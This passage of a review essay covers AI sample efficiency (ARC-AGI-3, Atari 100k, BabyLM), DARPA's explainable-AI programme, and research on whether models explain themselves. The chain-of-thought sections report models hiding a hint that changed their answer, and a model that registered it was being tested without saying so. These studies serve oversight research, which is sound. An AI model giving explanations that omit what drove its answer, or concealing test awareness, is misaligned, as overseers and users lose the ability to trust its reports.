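A program can therefore beat the human average by doing well at a few games that reward fast reflexes, while learning very little about others. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) notes that the games are also deterministic. The same actions always lead to the same result, so a program can benefit from memorising a sequence that works.

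Even so, this is the best evidence that machines don't always need a vast amount of experience to learn. These programs usually start each game with an untrained network, so two hours of play is all the experience they have, whereas the human tester brought a lifetime of it. But Atari 100k leaves out the other half of the Frostbite Challenge, since it doesn't require a program to switch to a new goal or learn by watching someone else play.

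### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Researchers have tuned their methods on Omniglot and Atari for years. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, and he designed a series of tests to make such tuning harder. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. This is a very pure form of few-shot learning. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. The winning entry in its 2025 competition scored 24%.

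However, in *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) said it believed leading models had in effect been trained for both tests. Google's Gemini 3 had used the tests' own numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention it. The foundation therefore used games instead of puzzles in its new test, kept most of them private, and made the private ones deliberately different from the 25 it published.

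Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and can click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied on basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. Such knowledge is close to what Lake and his co-authors called start-up software. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

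The score measures how economically the player learns. If a typical successful human needs h actions to finish a level and the machine needs a, then

level score = (h / a)²

with h/a capped at 1.15. Where a person needs 10 actions, a machine that also takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves.

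When the foundation says humans can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. An average person would not finish them all. The baseline h is the median among those who completed the level, so it is a fairly demanding standard.

ARC Prize now reports two setups. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself as it plays. In the adapted one, the developer's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

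| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch) | March 2026 | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported the November scores for the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapted setup to score 100%. ARC Prize's overall results table doesn't label the setups, but Fable presumably also used the adapted setup to score 97.7%.

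The adapted setup is the fairer comparison for judging sample efficiency because it gives the model no hints about the game and lets it keep its reasoning between moves, as human players do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, while GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The standard setup is still useful for testing whether a model can decide for itself what to write down.

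In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that a machine able to solve the games might still need many more actions than a person, an expectation that held for about six months.

How Astra played is also relevant to the task force's idea that explanatory models could enable rapid learning. Its notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and the required order of moves, in a compact shorthand it made up as it went along. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had argued in 2017 for richer kinds of model. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the use of symbolic world models vindicating and said the key question was how robust the ability is.

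ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It did not report whether OpenAI had trained Astra on large numbers of similar games, a shortcut the foundation had warned about in March. Astra is unlikely to have memorised answers to the private games, but it could still have had long practice at this type of puzzle. If Irie and Lake are right, such practice is how a network becomes good at learning.

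Smaller systems have made progress too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that used an openly available model and ran on one graphics processor without internet access. Its agents try short bursts of moves, then record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. They scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with no training on the test games, although one of the two submissions Frieder selected used weights trained on earlier runs of such agents. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

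An AI system that finishes games in few moves can still cost more than human players. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### How many childhoods?

Astra had an enormous amount of preparation before its first ARC-AGI-3 game. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate that a child needs fewer than 100 million words to acquire a language, and that large language models need 1,000 to 10,000 times more. The best models use trillions of words, according to Irie and Lake. At 100 million words per child, 10,000 children together would hear one trillion.

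BabyLM is a contest to train the best language model on a fixed amount of text, roughly what a child encounters. The first round drew more than 30 submissions, and the winners outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. These results are encouraging, but the contest tested grammar and fairly basic language understanding. Nobody has shown that a model trained on 100 million words can learn new tasks from a prompt as GPT-6 Astra does.

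In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 ARC puzzles in an hour and a half. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% and 95.8% on ARC Prize's own versions of the two tests. Most of the difference must come from what the larger model had learned beforehand, its size, and the time it spends reasoning.

One reading of these numbers is that pre-training takes the place of both evolution and upbringing. Both sides agreed in 2017 that no human learner starts from nothing, and a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection. Word counts also leave out everything a child sees, touches and tries. On this view, a fair comparison starts after pre-training for the model and after upbringing for the person, and by that comparison the best models have caught up with people on some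 tasks.

The other reading is that pre-training is a different way of learning that needs far more data. Children cannot inherit a comparable amount of information through evolution, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while a trillion words of text fill several thousand gigabytes. The genome also doesn't contain the particulars of any one language, such as English vocabulary. Children learn these from the words they hear, which amount to a tiny fraction of a model's data.

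The second reading fits the evidence on language better. Evolution explains why a learner needs preparation, but not why a machine needs so much text. The second reading fits the Atari programs less well, because they learn some games from scratch in two hours. Current methods seem to need little data to learn a small, self-contained world, but a great deal to gain the general knowledge that lets a program do a new task from a prompt alone.

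People also keep what they learn. A medical student who watches a procedure on Monday can build on it on Friday. A model loses what it learned in context once the context is gone, unless it has saved notes, as Frieder's agents do, or its developers retrain its weights, which can damage older skills. In 2024, Irie and Lake still listed learning one task after another without such losses as an unsolved problem.

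## Can AI explain itself to the people it works with?

Language models now give fluent reasons for almost anything they do, and an ordinary person can follow them. That satisfies the human-like AI goal as the task force wrote it. But the reasons often leave out something that changed the answer, and people who work with AI don't reliably make better decisions when it explains itself.

### Clear, faithful and useful

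Suppose a bank's AI system refuses Maria a loan and gives the reason as her income being too low for the amount she wants. The explanation is clear but false, because the system refused her based on her postcode and would have done so at twice the income. Anyone with access to the system could find this out by changing one entry on the form at a time. Maria can't do that, so she may spend a year looking for better-paid work and then get the same refusal.

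Her explanation was clear but not faithful. A printout of every weight in the bank's network would be accurate, but Maria could do nothing with it. Usefulness is separate from both clarity and accuracy, and researchers have to measure it by what people do. A loan officer with forty files to clear might make worse decisions after reading a clear and accurate page about each one.

### DARPA's programme, 2017 to 2021

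The largest federal effort on the problem began with DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), which predated the plan. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA artificial intelligence project aims to help humans and machines get along* (2016), full proposals were due on 1 November, and the work was to start in May 2017 and last four years.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the programme's aim as systems that end users can understand and "appropriately trust", which means relying on a system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. In a 2017 progress update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, David Gunning, who ran the programme, listed the questions a user should be able to answer. They include why the system didn't do something else, when it fails, and how to correct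 an error. Maria's bank could not have honestly answered any of these questions with its sentence about income.

Several teams built explainable systems, and another worked on the psychology of explanation. The builders took three approaches, which Matt Turek of DARPA set out in 2021 in *Explainable AI (XAI)*:

- They changed deep networks so that the networks learned features people could recognise, or produced explanations along with their answers.
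- They used other kinds of model with a more readable structure, including causal models.
- They treated the finished system as a sealed box, experimented on it, and fitted a simpler model that behaved in roughly the same way.

The last approach works on any system, but the simpler model is only an approximation, so its explanations can be wrong about the original.

Some results helped engineers more than users. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the parts of an image a classifier was using with the evidence it had used in training, and used mismatches to correct its first guess. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained a system that looks for collapsed lungs on scans by showing radiologists well-chosen examples of what it had learned. In a user study, the radiologists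 could then predict the system's diagnosis better than they could predict the condition itself.

The programme's user studies had about 12,700 participants, 10,800 of whom took part unsupervised, on services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Users preferred systems that gave explanations. But Turek reported that explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and that the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Preference is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation helps. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, which is encouraging because catching errors is the main reason to want them.

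Another finding was that letting users give a self-driving system written advice raised their trust much more than explanations alone did. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on the programme, concluded that explanations have to be highly tailored to their setting, which is sensible but discouraging for anyone who hoped for a general method.

### Do models state the reasons that changed their answers?

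Most of that work concerned systems that could not produce language. Language models created the opposite problem, because they can always produce an explanation. Many now write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length.

Researchers can test such reasoning by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

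Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The measure was

faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledged the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the written reasoning treated the answer as depending on the hint. Young also tried a more lenient method that searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three AI judges.

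| What the hint claimed | Switches | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by words and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
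| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The result in the row about the professor is the second worst by one method and the best by the other, probably because models' explanations often mention the professor but then justify the answer on other grounds. Whether such an explanation counts as faithful depends on whether it must state that the professor influenced the answer or only mention the professor.

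By Claude's judgment, the models' acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic experiment. Young attributes the gap partly to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader standard for acknowledgment. A single percentage is therefore not a reliable measure of a model's faithfulness. The experiment can also understate faithfulness, because a model that changes its answer for an unrelated reason will sometimes land on the hinted answer by chance, and then its explanation can be accurate without mentioning the hint.

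For ordinary users, where the acknowledgment appears matters more. A word search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who reads only the answer would therefore usually not learn about the hint. The prompt asked the models to select one answer and not to justify it, so the evidence doesn't fully support Young's interpretation that they suppress what they have recognised.

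*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also reason unfaithfully on standard benchmarks, without artificially planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. Both that paper and *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length reason more faithfully than others. On some problems, a model can guarantee faithfulness by translating the question into a computer program and letting the program work out the answer, so that the stated steps are the ones that produced it. Most of what people ask an assistant can't be written as a program, so this method doesn't apply to it.

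### Can a model observe itself?

An explanation can be faithful only if whatever produces it has some access to the real cause. The training described earlier does not obviously give a language model that access. The model learns from human writing, which is full of people describing their own thoughts, and it could imitate those descriptions without observing its own workings.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a Claude model could detect a change to its own activations, the numbers passing through a network as it processes text. He recorded the model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control text, which left a pattern representing "all caps". In an unrelated conversation, he told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed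 one. Claude Opus 4.1 said it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before the pattern had affected its own text, so it couldn't have guessed from reading what it had written.

The two best models, Opus 4 and 4.1, managed this about 20% of the time at the best settings. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that the colourful details in the models' reports may be invented.

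In another of his experiments, which is closer to everyday explanation, the researchers put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called it an accident. When they also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activations, it said it had intended the word. The model seems to have checked its earlier internal state before answering, rather than just inventing a story, but it still claimed to have made a choice that it hadn't made.

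In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best point in the network, Alibaba's Qwen3 detected an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies, and it never reported one in 30 trials without an injection. It named the right concept 13.9% of the time at best. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts it named, 3,542 were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then fill in a common, concrete word.

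In their controls, injection at one setting also led Qwen3 to say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It detected injections at a higher rate, so some real signal remains, but part of the effect is a general tendency to say yes to odd questions. Wording can also bias a model toward "no". In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model's most likely reply was "no" whether or not the researchers had injected anything, until better prompts raised its accuracy to as much as 84%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found that detection was strongest when models played the assistant role they had learned in later training, which suggests that developers could train for it.

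Lederman and Mahowald compare their result to a well-known account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people register something real and then make up a plausible story about it. If that is right, the models explain themselves much as people do, and a hospital or a bank should want better explanations. All of these experiments also test whether a model can spot a foreign pattern in its activations. To explain why it refused Maria's loan, a model would have to trace an ordinary decision through billions of calculations, and no one has shown that a model can do that by introspection.

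### Reading the network instead

Interpretability researchers examine a model's activations directly so that they don't have to rely on the model's own account. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the more information about them the description must contain.

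Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but had not said so, which reading its answers could not have revealed. However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description might contain errors that the second copy has learned to ignore. The researchers therefore checked their findings by other methods.

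This kind of translation is part of a change of plan at the company. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) described a similar turn away from full reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

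This is a setback for anyone who hoped that researchers would soon understand a network completely and could then explain its outputs faithfully on demand. Tools that explain only part of a network can still catch a false explanation, but their users are specialists at the companies that own the models, and a patient or a loan applicant has no way to run them.

### Assistants and tutors

The task force predicted that systems able to explain themselves would make good assistants and tutors. The best test of its prediction about assistants is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

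People working with AI did better on average than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the pair 69%, because people too often overruled the AI when it was right. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%. As in these examples, pairs generally gained when the person was the stronger partner and lost when the AI was, presumably because a person who knows the subject can also tell when to ignore advice. Results were better for creating things than for making decisions, though few of the experiments involved creative work.

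Adding explanations made no significant difference to how well the pairs did. Some explanations may still help, since the experiments used many kinds and DARPA's studies found that explanations help on hard tasks and when the AI is wrong. But the finding is evidence against the idea that explaining is what makes a system a good assistant. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them involved anything like a current language model. Better models may make the result worse in one respect, because the AI will be the stronger partner on more decisions.

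AI tutors have done better. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic in a well-taught class and another at home from an AI tutor, with the order depending on the group. Median gains on tests were more than twice as large with the tutor, and students typically spent less time. The designers had given the tutor worked solutions to reduce its mistakes and instructed it to reveal one step at a time. The trial covered only two lessons at a very selective university, and students were tested straight afterwards.

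The design of the AI seems to matter a great deal. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey and gave some of them AI help during maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems in practice than classmates without AI, but scored 17% lower than them in an exam once the chatbot was taken away. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help avoided most of this harm, but students who used it did no better in the exam than classmates who had practised without AI.

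So the forecast about tutors was partly right, but for a reason the task force did not give. The Harvard tutor explained physics without having to explain itself. A student learning about fluid flow needs correct physics at the right pace, and has little need to know why a network chose one sentence over another. Faithful self-explanation matters far more for an assistant whose advice somebody must accept or reject.

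### Must a good partner be human-like?

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks that human likeness is often the wrong aim for AI. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that when a machine imitates what workers do, it can replace them, so they lose bargaining power and the machine's owners gain it. If the machine instead does what people can't, workers are still needed and can insist on a share of the proceeds. He also argues that imitation limits what machines can achieve, since automating every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks plenty of pots and tunics but no vaccines or aeroplanes. He would change the incentives that now favour imitation: researchers admire human-level performance, firms find it easier to replace a task than to redesign the work, and the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital.

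*Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same cognitive science as the 2017 programme, and Joshua Tenenbaum helped write both papers. It proposes "thought partners" that understand their users, that users can understand, and that share with them an accurate picture of the world. A programming partner should work out the programmer's goals and misunderstandings, and a medical one should allow for a doctor's limited time. Designers would give the machine an explicit model of the user's goals, possibly false beliefs and limited attention, and the machine would update that model by Bayes' rule as the user speaks and acts.

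Such a partner needs to know how people think, but it doesn't have to think that way itself, just as a chess coach must recognise a beginner's mistakes without making them. DARPA's teams found that every explanation needed tailoring, and the proposal suggests that they lacked a system that can tell what a particular listener already knows. But Collins and colleagues offer a design argument, and it is still unknown whether hand-built models of people would work better than what a large language model learns from text and feedback. Results on learning since 2017 give reason to doubt that they would, because networks have repeatedly learned through training what cognitive scientists expected to have to build in.

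The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Brynjolfsson objects to machines that copy people's work, while Collins and colleagues want machines that understand the people doing it. Neither goal determines whether people keep their jobs. A system that understands what an expert wants and why would be an excellent colleague, but an employer might reasonably question whether the expert is still needed.
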